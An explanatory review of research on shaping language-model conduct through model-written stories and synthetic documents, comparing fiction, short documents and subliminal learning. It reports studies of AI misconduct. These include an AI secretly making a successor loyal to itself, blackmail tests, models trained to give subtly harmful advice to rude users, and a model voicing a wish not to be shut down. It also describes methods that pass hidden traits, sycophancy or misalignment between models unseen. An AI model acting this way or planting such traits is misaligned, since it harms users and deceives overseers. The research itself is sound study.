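Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards, and tested them on 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, and the model answers with a letter. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers asked every question in eight forms, swapping the order of the options, because small models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

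Their main experiment used short documents, averaging about 740 tokens. Some were science fiction passages or film plot summaries, but many imitated news articles, research papers and textbook chapters. Each portrayed an AI in a situation like one of the test questions and explained why it rejected the bad option. With these documents in the training data, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On 1,503 questions that no documents had been written for, it fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model that had never seen the documents.

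In an appendix, the team tested Hyperstition's fiction in place of the short documents. They added 5,219 retold novels (881 million tokens) to one model's midtraining and 28,872 of the XXF stories (346 million tokens) to another's. Both models had been trained on web text with the documents about AI filtered out. They did substantially worse than a model trained on the short documents, and the paper reports this as a negative result. With the same filtered text, adding the short documents in midtraining had reduced misaligned choices to about 2%.

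The XXF stories seemed to help somewhat. A model told that it was one of the beings in them made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary, unfiltered text. However, filtering alone had already reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, so the stories may account for little of the improvement. A fairer comparison would be with a filtered model trained without the stories, or with one told that it was a being that did not appear in its training data.

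Hyperstition's team became more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character. They noted that babies seem to prefer very simple, repetitive plots, and proposed that the next experiment should resemble *CocoMelon*, a cartoon of nursery rhymes for toddlers, more than a collection of short stories.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause can be isolated:

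| | Anthropic's "mental health" stories | XXF stories | Retold novels | Geodesic's short documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 30 million | 346 million | 881 million | About 500 million in midtraining |
| Tokens per text | 2,500 | 12,000 | 169,000 | 740 |
| Texts in 30 million tokens | 12,000 | 2,500 | 180 | 41,000 |
| Part played by the AI | Narration follows its thoughts | Often a minor character | Companion added to an existing plot | Makes the decision the document is about |
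| Likeness to the test | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Model | Commercial Claude models | 6.9 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Test | Acting as an agent, with email and other tools | Choosing between two options | Choosing between two options | Choosing between two options |

The amount of text can't explain this, because the novels contained more tokens than the short documents and almost thirty times as many as Anthropic's stories.

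Tice and colleagues suggested in an early draft that short documents provide a "more concentrated signal than long-form fiction", and the later paper develops the point. Next-token training counts every token equally, whether or not it describes a moral choice. If 600 tokens of a 12,000-token story describe what the good being does and why, only 5% of the training text bears on its conduct, and the rest covers setting, plot and other people. If 500 tokens of a 740-token document describe an AI's decision, the proportion is 68%. The same amount of text made up of short documents would contain more than thirteen times as much about good conduct, spread over many more situations.

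Density would also explain why Anthropic's stories did better than Hyperstition's. Anthropic's stories were about a fifth as long as the XXF stories, and because they were told largely through an AI's thoughts, much of their text was about how a good AI thinks.

The main rival explanation is that the training documents resembled the test, and Tice and colleagues say this may matter more. They wrote the short documents around their own test questions. Even the 1,503 questions without matching documents were written by the same model as the rest and concerned the same sort of high-stakes choice. A story about a kindly spirit in ancient Egypt teaches less about whether to deceive an evaluator. But Anthropic's stories also had little in common with the tests, and they helped. Resemblance therefore can't be necessary, at least for larger models, which may be better at applying a lesson from an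 ordinary conversation to an emergency. The Geodesic team also raise this possibility, and suspect that their own models were too small to apply lessons this way.

Different tests may also favour different kinds of training text. A small model choosing between two letters needs to recognise the good option, and short documents that name and reject the bad one are well suited to teaching that. An agent that discovers Kyle's affair while reading emails has no list of options and has to behave like a certain sort of character, which a story may be better at portraying. Tice and colleagues grant that the fiction covered a broader range of situations with more nuance. Their short documents barely changed the models' scores for broad personality traits such as agreeableness, which suggests a fairly narrow effect.

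A fair test of density would keep everything else fixed. A model could condense each XXF story to 700 tokens about the being's choices, and researchers could then train on equal amounts of the long and short versions. A companion experiment could put the being at the centre of long stories. Geodesic's researchers call for a comparison where the same models write both the special-token texts and the short documents, but neither they nor Hyperstition had published one by the time of the paper.

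### Direct, but not abstract

Later experiments suggest that developers should not skip stories and just state the rules, although the Geodesic result could easily be read as support for doing so.

For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a seven-clause charter. They trained models on documents about the charter, and then on example assignments that illustrated only five of the clauses. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% when it was trained without the charter documents. The improvement shrank, in both this model and a smaller one, when the team replaced the documents that showed clerks applying those two clauses with an equal amount of general description.

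*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different technique. The technique trains a model on documents in which a made-up token marks a mode where an assistant deliberately misbehaves, so that bad habits stay tied to the token. Documents that included examples of the misbehaviour consistently worked better than documents that only described the mode, but there were also more documents with examples.

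Models therefore seem to learn conduct best from particular cases, which stories provide. Geodesic's short documents also contained many cases, and some were fiction. They worked better than the long stories because they got to the decision quickly.

It is less clear whether the texts should also be repetitive. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) deliberately reused phrases such as "welfare considerations" across thousands of imitation institutional reports on many subjects. A small model trained on about 3,000 of them scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, against 40% for one trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the first model was also trained on 27 times as many tokens, and no model was trained on less repetitive reports for comparison. The reports portrayed concern for welfare as something competent institutions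 take for granted, without any instruction to care about animals. This is a crude form of implied judgement, and the model learned it.

### Clichés in the training data

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar project on a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, in June 2026. The researchers trained it on invented forum threads, emails, blog posts and papers in which Gemini displays good traits, and then on chats that demonstrated them. The documents improved behaviour on most of the team's safety tests but not all, and often added to the benefit of the chats. Before that, the documents had brought no improvement for weeks and had often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the right values when asked but didn't reliably act on them.

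The team's explanation of what went wrong resembles the critics' complaints. In many of the documents, a character criticised Gemini for something, then realised that Gemini had been right all along. The researchers called this the "conversion arc" and thought it sent the model a muddled message. They also screened out "propaganda", meaning text that praised the model in corporate language without giving reasons. For each new document, they first planned which trait it would show, how the trait would appear in Gemini's actions and why those actions displayed it. A reader might learn the reason from a character's inference or from the consequences, without an explicit statement.

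They also found that repeating a lesson can do harm even if every example is sensible. They trained the model on generated conversations in which it asked for clarification of vague requests, and it began asking for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". Similarly, if every story in a collection gives its AI an occasion for courage, a model may learn to be brave when nothing calls for it. Novels are less likely to cause this because their characters spend most of their time on matters that test no particular virtue. Those passages make novels a less efficient way to teach virtues, but they may help a model learn when a virtue doesn't apply.

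Google DeepMind made many changes at once and didn't test them separately, so nobody knows how much the clichés mattered. After the habit of opening with sympathy for the user's feelings was removed from the chat data, the model did it less, but its score on a related safety test stayed about the same. So some stylistic faults may spread to a model's prose without making its conduct worse.

### Do the gains last?

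OpenAI ran the closest thing to a replication, using Tice and colleagues' short documents but not the long fiction. It trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

On Geodesic's own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. The copies trained on documents about good and bad AIs behaved similarly on five of seven chat tests. The good-AI copy did better on a blackmail test, while the bad-AI copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ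 significantly.

OpenAI also found that both the good and the bad documents led to much better behaviour on the blackmail and wellbeing tests than no documents. Its researchers suggest that reading about AI misconduct of any kind may make the issue more salient to the model. Anthropic's comparison model wasn't trained on any stories, so some of the benefit credited to good characters might also come from the subject matter. Training another model on stories about wicked AIs would have shown how much. But the good documents led to better behaviour than the bad ones on OpenAI's blackmail test, so the characters' conduct probably matters there too.

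Results differ on how well such gains survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's later training was neutral, and most of the effects faded. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model lost its advantage after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction-following examples.

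Baines and colleagues also tested later training that conflicted with the charter. A model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time after training on 8,192 example assignments that fitted both the charter and the cheapest choice. When the team changed 164 of those examples (2%) so that the clerk broke the charter to save money, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. It could still recite the clauses, and in conversation it claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before.

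These persistence tests all used mostly or wholly expository documents, so the effects of training on fiction might last longer or fade sooner. But if 164 contrary examples can undo the effects of training on 190 million tokens of documents, the quality of the stories may matter less than whether the rest of a model's training agrees with them.

### The missing human stories

Neither the Anthropic nor the Geodesic experiments tested human-written fiction as an alternative to model-written fiction. Anthropic compared its stories with no stories, and Geodesic compared long model-written texts with short ones. Both studies therefore leave open whether human-written fiction would have worked better.

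The retold novels come closest to a test of human fiction, because their plots come from human authors. Their poor results suggest that a good plot isn't enough to improve behavior, at least in a small model answering two-choice questions. The results are weak evidence about the original books, since the retellings replaced the authors' sentences and added a character who is always good.

If density is what matters, human novels start at a disadvantage. *Huckleberry Finn* is nearly as long as the average retold novel, but Huck's two crises over Jim take up only a few pages. The critics could reply that much of a novel's moral knowledge lies in incidental details, such as the apron and the coat in the canoe, so novels contain far less padding than Geodesic assumes. That is plausible for a model's advice about a sick parent, but harder to believe for blackmail, which a model can recognize as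 wrong without subtle perception.

Human literature has hardly any admirable AIs, so whatever a model learned from it about conduct would also have to transfer from human characters to the assistant. In *Story Imprinting*, training on stories of only 500 to 1,000 words led the assistant to copy some of the characters' habits in conversations unrelated to stories.

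## Can a story teach a model something the text never states?

The critics' second premise is that training on a text passes on its texture as well as what it states. *Story Imprinting* tests a simple version of this by training models on stories in which a character's body language shows how they feel about a type of work, though nobody in the story says so. After training, the models' own choices of work moved towards the characters' tastes. Research on subliminal learning has also found that a model's writing can pass on traits that no reader could find in it, which matters when one model writes stories to train another.

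### Body language and spreadsheets

The researchers had one model write conversations in which one person asks for help and another gives it competently. The conversations were about either spreadsheets or emotional support, such as comforting someone who has lost a job or a pet, and neither speaker expressed any preference. A second model, Kimi-K2, turned each conversation into a story by adding narration around the dialogue. In one set of stories, the helper seems to like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support. In another set, these preferences are reversed, and in a neutral set, the narration implies no feelings about the task.

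In one story, Marco asks Mai to merge two spreadsheets. She already has the program open, and her fingertips rest on the grid like a pianist's on the keys. In another, Shan asks Reese for help with some formulas, and Reese's fingers stop mid-keystroke as though the air had thickened. Mai and Reese each agree to help right away and give good advice.

The team trained a chat model, Kimi-K2.6, on 4,000 stories from one set, presenting each story as the assistant's reply to a user's request. They then asked the assistant in ordinary chat which of two tasks it would prefer, and had it answer with a single letter. It chose the spreadsheet task over the emotional one 43% of the time after training on neutral stories, 66% after stories about helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% after stories about helpers who seemed to dislike them.

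The preferences also spread to tasks that no story had mentioned, and the researchers got similar results with stories about Latin and botany:

| Choice offered (the figures are for the first task) | Did the stories cover it? | After stories implying a liking | After stories implying a dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets or emotional support | Yes | 66% | 16% |
| Logic puzzles or comforting books and films | No | 61% | 32% |
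| Investing or gifts and celebrations | No | 50% | 37% |
| Latin or botany | Yes | 81% | 22% |
| Ancient Greek or zoology | No | 84% | 28% |
| Codes and ciphers or mushrooms | No | 70% | 50% |

After neutral stories, the model chose logic puzzles 36% of the time. Compared with that baseline, a liking for spreadsheets made it choose puzzles much more often, while a dislike of spreadsheets barely reduced how often it chose them.

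### Could the model have copied the wording?

A model that had read "I hate spreadsheets" thousands of times might just repeat it, so the design rules this out in several ways. The characters never mention a preference, and they give good advice whether or not they seem to enjoy the task. Two other models checked the narration, and the researchers threw out a story if either model found a named preference. For example, they removed a story that said a helper seemed to be reading from a manual he wished he could put down, but kept one in which a helper grips her pen until her knuckles go pale. The test also asked only for a letter, and no story shows a character choosing between tasks.

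So the model must have learned something more general than a phrase. But the stories were less subtle than "never states" suggests. The filter removed named preferences but kept named feelings, and its instructions give "dread settled in his chest" as an example of acceptable narration. Inferring dislike from dread is easy. It is harder to understand why Jim lays his coat in the canoe for Huck, because a reader has to know what Huck is planning, what Jim believes and what the coat is worth to a man who owns almost nothing. The model was also trained on thousands of stories with the same hint, while Jim's gesture with the coat happens only once.

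Reese's story also has a little of the moral complexity that critics look for in novels, because Reese doesn't want to help but does so anyway, and does it well. A reader might think Reese is considerate. The test measured only whether the assistant came to share Reese's dislike, so nobody knows whether it also learned that one should help anyway.

### Unstated bad conduct

Another experiment in the same paper used stories to teach models a pattern of behaviour. In some of the stories, a helper gives good advice until the other person insults them, then stays calm and friendly while giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers told the model that wrote the narration not to comment on anyone's actions or describe their thoughts, so the stories never state that the advice is bad or that the helper wants revenge.

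OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned the pattern from 100 such stories mixed with 5,900 harmless ones. In new conversations about medicine, money and other subjects, it gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave rude users harmful advice 0.9% of the time.

Some of that 16% may have come from the assistant dropping its warnings to placate an angry user rather than from sabotage, so the researchers ran a stricter test. In one scenario, a user mentions having an eight-month-old son, insults the assistant's writing style, and asks whether to stir banana or honey into the boy's oatmeal. Honey can give infants botulism. The model trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the dangerous option, but one trained on 2,000 did so 8% to 64% of the time, depending on the scenario. The clearest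 evidence of deliberate sabotage therefore comes from a model trained on a collection in which a third of the stories showed it.

This supports the worry about *Huckleberry Finn* that a story can pass on a prejudice without stating it. No sentence in the sabotage stories recommends revenge. The researchers didn't test a didactic version in which the narrator condemns the helper, so their results can't show whether a stated moral would have protected the model.

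### The assistant learns most from characters like itself

To find out which characters influence an assistant most, the researchers gave characters different odd habits. In 4,000 stories the helper is friendly and useful, and in half of those the helper starts talking about bees when told not to do something. In another 4,000 stories the helper is dismissive, wants the conversation to end, and talks about crows in the same situation. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on all 8,000 stories, and also on a second collection with the bees and crows swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn.

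When users later told the assistant not to do something, it showed the friendly character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The paper calls this tendency to pick up more from characters who resemble the assistant the affinity effect. The gap was smaller when both characters were polite but only one was giving help. The assistant then picked up the helper's habit about 30% of the time and the help-seeker's about 20%.

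The model had also learned the dismissive character's habit. When instructed to be dismissive, it mostly showed that habit instead. A model can therefore learn a good deal from a character without showing any sign of it in its ordinary behavior as an assistant.

These results fit poorly with Anthropic's persona selection model, which treats training text as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. A story about two people discussing a denim repair contains no evidence about the Assistant, and no familiar type of person starts talking about bees whenever they are forbidden to do something. *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that the model learns to continue a certain kind of situation in a certain way, and that a chat with a user can resemble that situation enough to trigger the same continuation.

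### Moral views and university sweatshirts

Some of the similarities that matter are hard to guess. The researchers wrote stories in which a character argues either that protecting future generations should be among our highest priorities or that people alive today should come first. The character also has a university sweatshirt or cup, with the university's name left blank. The researchers filled in the blanks last, using elite names such as Yale or less prestigious ones such as Wichita State, so the collections differed only in those names.

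GPT-4.1 moved towards whichever view the elite characters held. When they argued for future generations, 55% of its answers to open questions favoured future generations, compared with 21% when they argued for people alive today and 27% when the researchers assigned the universities at random.

The sweatshirt works like a telling detail in a novel, but it is a bad reason to hold a moral view. The detail is also obvious, since similar stories in the paper mention the university about five times each, which the researchers admit is very unnatural. The effect was less stable for the odd habits. With one pair of animals, adding narration reduced the gap between elite and other universities from 25 percentage points to 3.

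The collection with randomly assigned universities gave both moral views equal space, but training on it still changed the model. When choosing between two charities, GPT-4.1 picked the one focused on the future 16% of the time before training and 69% afterwards. The researchers don't explain this change. It suggests developers can't assume that stories presenting both sides of a question will leave a model's views unchanged.

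In all of these stories, the characters argue for their views aloud. The paper shows that a model can learn an unstated preference and an openly argued moral view, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn a moral view that a story only implies, which is what the critics care about most.

### What this means for novels

If the affinity effect holds for novels, an assistant should learn relatively little from Huck, an uneducated boy who lies fluently and never advises anyone. Most fictional characters are also unlike a chatbot, because they are busy with their own love affairs, debts and grudges. The effect would also give some protection against learning from villains, and the assistant did learn less from a saboteur than from a sincere helper.

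A few literary characters closely resemble an assistant, but they aren't always good examples for one. Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comedies, is polite and very well informed, and he solves his employer's problems, often by deceiving him. An assistant trained on these books might learn more from Jeeves than from Huck, including the idea that it is fine to trick people for their own good.

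The shortage of admirable AIs in literature may matter less than it seems. *Story Imprinting* reports that, in preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans. It also cites a 2023 study in which Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced particular answers. When a model said it didn't want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. So human characters can affect an assistant when their situation resembles its own, even if they have different manners.

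Critics could reply that much of a novel's wisdom belongs to its author. A model that took on Huck's traits might learn his kindness or his guilt, but the novel's judgement of slavery isn't one of his traits. *Story Imprinting* tests only what an assistant takes from characters, not whether it adopts an outlook that only the author holds.

The stories were also much simpler than novels. They were very short and had no clear plot. Models wrote all of them, and most of the training used only these stories. When the researchers trained a base model on the rival characters' stories mixed with ordinary pretraining text, the habits transferred much more weakly. A novel among trillions of tokens of web pages may have even less effect.

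### Traits that no reader could find

A careful reader could see that Reese dislikes spreadsheets. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, with an experiment that Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
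2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The students named owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud's team also trained students on numbers from a broadly misaligned teacher. Those students became misaligned too, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations.

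A later experiment is closer to the case of stories because it trained models on paraphrased sentences. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. They kept only the paraphrases that another model judged faithful to the original. When the teacher had been told to love dolphins, its student models named dolphins as their favourite 19 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no such instruction. The effect was 11 points for eagles, but under 4 for wolves, elephants and owls.

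The content of the sentences made little difference. When the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults to dolphins, such as a claim that they are vicious bullies, the students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. If this holds for moral traits, a model with a hidden fault could pass it on through stories that condemn it. But Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences, and only in one small model.

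### Why the student usually has to be a relative

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. At each point in a text, a language model represents what it has read as a long list of internal numbers. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these numbers can change the model's behaviour in a particular way. They found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, shifting the teacher's internal numbers in the same direction whatever it is writing. The shift slightly changes which random numbers the teacher picks. A student with the same internal wiring can predict those random numbers better by learning the same shift, which also makes it more likely to say that it loves cats.

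Another model represents cats differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't have the same effect on it. Blank and colleagues also found that preferences didn't transfer when no single vector could produce them, as with giraffes and frogs in one model. Moral discernment is therefore unlikely to transfer this way, since it has to respond to the details of each case and is hard to imagine as the effect of one constant vector.

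The teacher and student don't have to be identical models, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many thousands of student models on number lists from teacher models in the same or different families of small models. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two started from different random weights and read their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did, and their median gain was 0.8 points.

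A developer's next model may therefore not be closely related to its current one. The two will have similar weights if the company builds the new model by training the old base model further, but their weights may have little in common if it starts again from random ones.

### Does this affect stories written for training?

Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning would happen in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a money-saving method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also faded when the student's standing instructions changed. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with its training instructions but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before any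 training.

Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when they trained all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest set of added weights. But more data strengthened the effect, and training all the weights also passed on the preference when they used far more lists. Midtraining usually changes all of a model's weights, which should weaken the effect, but it can also involve hundreds of millions of tokens from one writer. These experiments don't show which of the two factors matters more.

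If the effect does occur, it could help as well as harm. Anthropic gave the constitution to the model that wrote its first stories, much as Cloud's team told a teacher model to love owls. A closely related student might then behave better partly because of traits passed on from the writer, and researchers would credit the plot and characters. The student also might not acquire exactly the same trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also acquire related preferences, often more strongly than they acquire the teacher's own.

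The spreadsheet experiment has the same possible flaw, since one Kimi model wrote the narration and another learned from it. But the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, which comes from a different company. After training on the stories that implied a liking for spreadsheets, GPT-4.1 chose them 67% of the time, up from 24% before training, so that increase can't depend on a shared lineage. After the stories that implied a dislike, it chose them 19% of the time, but neutral stories also lowered the rate substantially, so the body language may have contributed little to the drop.

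Stories can also carry faint traces that a reader could find. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions, and researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the thing it favoured. Student models from other families still picked up the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle signs of the preference in the text that people and models could often spot. A story has far more room for such signs than a list of numbers does, and they can influence a model from any family.

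### Human writing and the models that select it

Human authors' tastes also influence every sentence they write. But no model is a copy of Mark Twain, so a model can't learn his outlook by reproducing his internal state. Whatever it learns from him must come from patterns that readers with different minds could, in principle, also find. In this respect, human fiction is safer than stories written by a model closely related to the one being trained.

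The advantage weakens if a model chooses which human texts to use. A method called logit-linear selection starts from an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A model scores each pair by how much a hidden instruction, for example to flatter people, would increase its leaning towards the preferred answer:

score = [log P(preferred | prompt, instruction) − log P(rejected | prompt, instruction)] − [log P(preferred | prompt) − log P(rejected | prompt)]

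Suppose the model normally assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one, and eight times the probability when instructed to flatter. The score is log 8 − log 2, or about 1.39. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student to favour the preferred answers, without showing it the instruction.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small model selected 25,000 pairs from 740,000 in this way. Several different student models became more sycophantic after training on one selection and more misaligned after training on another. Feng and colleagues also passed on a bias using pairs selected from human-written Reddit comments.

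A developer who asked a model to pick the most morally valuable novels from a library might bring that model's leanings into the training data by the same route. The experiments used pairs of short answers and a different kind of training, so the effect of choosing whole books is unknown. Having people or several unrelated models choose the books would reduce the risk.

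## Do model-written stories treat moral questions differently from human ones?

Model-written stories explain their morals more often than human ones, leave less doubt about whether their heroes acted well, and more often end with a character coming to terms with something. This supports the critics' third premise, that model-written moral fiction lacks moral texture, but only as a claim about how common these traits are, since about half of human stories also explain their morals and nearly a quarter of model-written ones don't.

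### Six versions of each story

The largest comparison is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), which used 10,272 human short stories from anthologies in Books3, a dataset of published books. A Gemini model read each story and wrote a prompt of up to 120 words for a similar story. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt, apart from 24 refusals. Including the human originals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

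The researchers had GPT-5.1 look for differences between them:

1. It summarised all six versions of 100 stories in a fixed template covering characters, plot, setting and narration, which removed most of the original wording.
2. It compared the versions without knowing who had written which.
3. It turned the differences into questions with fixed answers, such as how explicitly a story states its moral on a scale from 1 to 5.

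Merging duplicates left 304 questions, which the paper calls features. Gemini 3 Flash then read every story and answered all of them.

Models annotated the stories, so the findings depend on how accurate the annotations are. When Gemini repeated the task, its two sets of answers agreed at 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two people answered 240 of the questions. They agreed with Gemini at 0.84 on average and with each other at 0.74, so Gemini's annotations seem about as reliable as a person's. But the 240 questions covered only 12 stories, and few of the questions can have been about morals.

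The features capture a difference between human and model-written stories. The team trained a classifier on the 257 features that don't depend on style, and it scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling the two kinds apart, on a measure that gives both equal weight. Classifiers trained on the text itself scored above 99, so wording still distinguishes them more reliably than plot does.

### More morals and less doubt

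Thirty features separated human stories from those of all five models especially reliably. Several of them concern how a story handles moral questions:

| Feature | Model-written | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 77% | 52% |
| How explicitly the story states its themes or morals (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.28 |
| Weight given to moral or philosophical questions (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.26 |
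| Characters debate philosophical questions | 59% | 34% |
| The story presents the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 38% | 59% |
| The protagonist's choice settles the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The main events end in acceptance or understanding | 47% | 27% |

Model-written stories give moral questions more weight than human stories do, but they less often leave the answers to the reader. Implied judgement, mixed motives and open conflict, which are all part of the moral texture of *Huckleberry Finn*, therefore seem rarer in model-written stories.

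Good choices also have more power over events in model-written stories than in human ones. Huck decides to go to hell for Jim's sake, but Miss Watson has already freed Jim in her will. A model would be more likely to have Huck's choice save Jim. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on machine storytelling, cites related findings that model-written stories are more uniformly positive than human ones, and that readers find human endings more surprising and prefer them.

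The evidence is less clear on whether models lack telling details. They use more physical detail than people do, and they convey emotion mainly through the body in 81% of their stories, compared with 38% of human stories. Human writers are more likely just to name the feeling. The models follow the usual advice to show rather than tell more closely, but a tight chest only shows that someone is afraid, whereas the coat that Jim lays in the canoe also shows what he believes about Huck. None of the thirty features measures what characters give up by acting well.

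Stories that give more weight to moral questions don't necessarily explore them more deeply. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-5-mini score stories from 1 to 5 on how deeply they explore morality, mortality and the meaning of life. Fifty classic stories averaged 3.95, thirty from old commercial magazines 3.68, and twenty by language models 2.59. The last figure is weak evidence about current models, because the twenty stories came from versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama, and the researchers deliberately included five poor stories. The score also doesn't separate morality from mortality and the meaning of life.

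The magazine stories are more informative because their scores didn't differ significantly from those of the classics, so pulp fiction also had whatever the judge was detecting. This makes it less worrying that *StoryScope*'s human sample includes horror, fantasy and detective stories as well as literary fiction. It also suggests that a developer who wanted human moral texture might not need great literature.

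### How big is the difference?

The table makes the stories look more different than they are overall, because Russell and colleagues picked its thirty features partly for their large gaps, at least 20 percentage points or 0.2 on a scale. Most of the 304 features didn't meet the criteria.

The prompts may also have widened the gaps. The researchers told Gemini to convey each story's theme in the prompts it wrote, and one prompt asks for a story about a bone specialist whose police work challenges her detachment, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A writer given that prompt, unlike the human author, is likely to end with her changed perspective and may well state it outright. A fairer test would give the models only the characters and the opening situation.

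Even if the figures are accurate, human and model-written stories overlap a lot. In an equal mix of the two, only about 60% of the stories whose narrator explains the theme would be model-written.

A developer could also keep only stories whose narrator doesn't comment on the theme, whose protagonist is morally mixed, and whose ending doesn't rest on acceptance or understanding. If these features were independent, about 21% of the human stories in this collection (roughly 2,100) and 5% of the model-written ones (roughly 2,400) would qualify. The features probably aren't independent, and a story could have all three and still be shallow. But models can write more stories on request, so a low rate mostly raises the cost of each story that qualifies.

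### One premise with two endings

In the invented bakery story, Tomas miscounts the till, and the owner blames Ines, who is new. The two endings below are also invented. The first has habits that are more common in model-written stories:

> "I closed up," Tomas said. His chest tightened, and the smell of burnt sugar seemed to fill the room. The owner looked at him for a long moment, then nodded. Ines smiled across the counter. Walking home, Tomas understood that the forty euros had never mattered. What mattered was being someone a newcomer could trust.

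The second has habits that are more common in human ones:

> "Ines did," Tomas said. By lunchtime he was ashamed of it. The owner took the forty euros out of her first week's pay, and Tomas, who wrote the rota, gave her his Sundays, which paid double. By Christmas she had made the money back several times over. She told everyone he was the only person there who had been kind to her.

In the first ending, telling the truth solves the problem without any bad consequences, and the narrator explains why it was right. In the second, Tomas does something mean and then something generous, and never admits what he did. The narrator doesn't say whether the Sundays make up for the lie, and readers have to notice for themselves that Ines is grateful to the person who wronged her.

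The second ending isn't obviously better training data, even though most people would call it better fiction. *Story Imprinting* found that assistants take on habits of characters who resemble them, so a model might learn from this Tomas to hide a mistake and quietly compensate the victim. But a story can have texture without bad behaviour. In a third version, Tomas could confess and lose his job, Ines could get his shifts, and the narrator could stop there.

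### Human stories vary more

Russell and colleagues used each story's answers to the questions as coordinates, so that similar stories lay close together. Human stories were on average 22% further from their own centre than a typical model's stories were from theirs. The researchers also ranked stories by distance from their 25 nearest neighbours. The human version was the most unusual of the six for 57.8% of the prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

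These distances cover every kind of narrative choice, so a story can count as unusual because of its flashbacks and still have an ordinary moral. Models also wrote about half of the most unusual 1% of stories, although there were five times as many model-written stories as human ones.

The five models also differ from one another. Claude's stories are the most distinctive and the most restrained. Their events escalate less than those of any other group, their narrative voice is the most uniform, and Claude favours epilogues and quiet endings. Claude follows storytelling conventions rather than challenging them in 62% of its stories, compared with 39% to 56% for the human writers and the other models. GPT-5.4 is more willing than the other models to subvert a reader's expectations and to leave a reconciliation ambiguous.

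The choice of model could therefore matter when a developer generates stories for training. Claude's restraint may suit the calm, psychologically healthy AI characters that Kutasov and colleagues wanted. But it may also produce stories in which the pressure to do wrong never becomes very strong, and these would prepare a model poorly for a honeypot evaluation.

### Better sentences don't fix the plot

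Developers might try to edit the clichés out of model-written stories. Russell and colleagues tested this by having Gemini find and rewrite faulty passages in 278 of its own stories, guided by examples from professional writers. The edits targeted seven kinds of fault, including cliché, purple prose and redundant exposition. The classifier that ignores style scored 95.5 on the original stories and 93.9 on the edited ones.

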